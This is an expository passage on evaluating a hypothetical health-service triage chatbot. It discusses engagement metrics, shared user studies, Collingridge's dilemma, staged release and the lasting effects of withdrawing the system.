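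Companies also have data from their existing users, which cost much less to collect. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that clicks, speed and repeat visits show whether a product achieves the company's goals, which may differ from the user's. A patient whom the chatbot wrongly reassures may close the app quickly and feel satisfied. The health service can discover the mistake only by linking the chatbot's records to hospital admissions, which the developer can't do alone.

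The developer of a general-purpose model can't run a user study for every possible use. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that the developer imagine likely uses and test the most dangerous ones first, while the companies that build applications study their own users. A small clinic probably can't afford a study with 200 volunteers, but a national health service could pay for one and share the results with every clinic that uses the same version in the same way.

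The timing of the evidence is harder to improve. Weidinger and colleagues describe *Collingridge's dilemma*, in which a technology is easiest to change early on, when people know least about its effects. By the time they know most, change has become difficult. Developers can at least update software after release. They can also release it in stages, but this helps less with subtle faults than with obvious ones. If only a tenth of patients use the chatbot at first, a fault that doubles the rate of serious outcomes affects 0.4 extra patients a month instead of 4, but the health service needs roughly ten times as long to notice it. If the chatbot instead told most stroke patients to wait, the hospital would notice within days, while nine tenths of patients were still using something else.

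Withdrawing the chatbot can stop bad advice, but some systemic effects would continue. If the chatbot runs for five years and the nurses who answered the telephones have retired, switching it off won't bring them back. The health service would have to consider this before the launch, when the only evidence is from forecasts, small pilots and experience with similar technology. It could try the chatbot in one region and keep the telephone line open everywhere else, then compare how many urgent patients in each region get to hospital in time.
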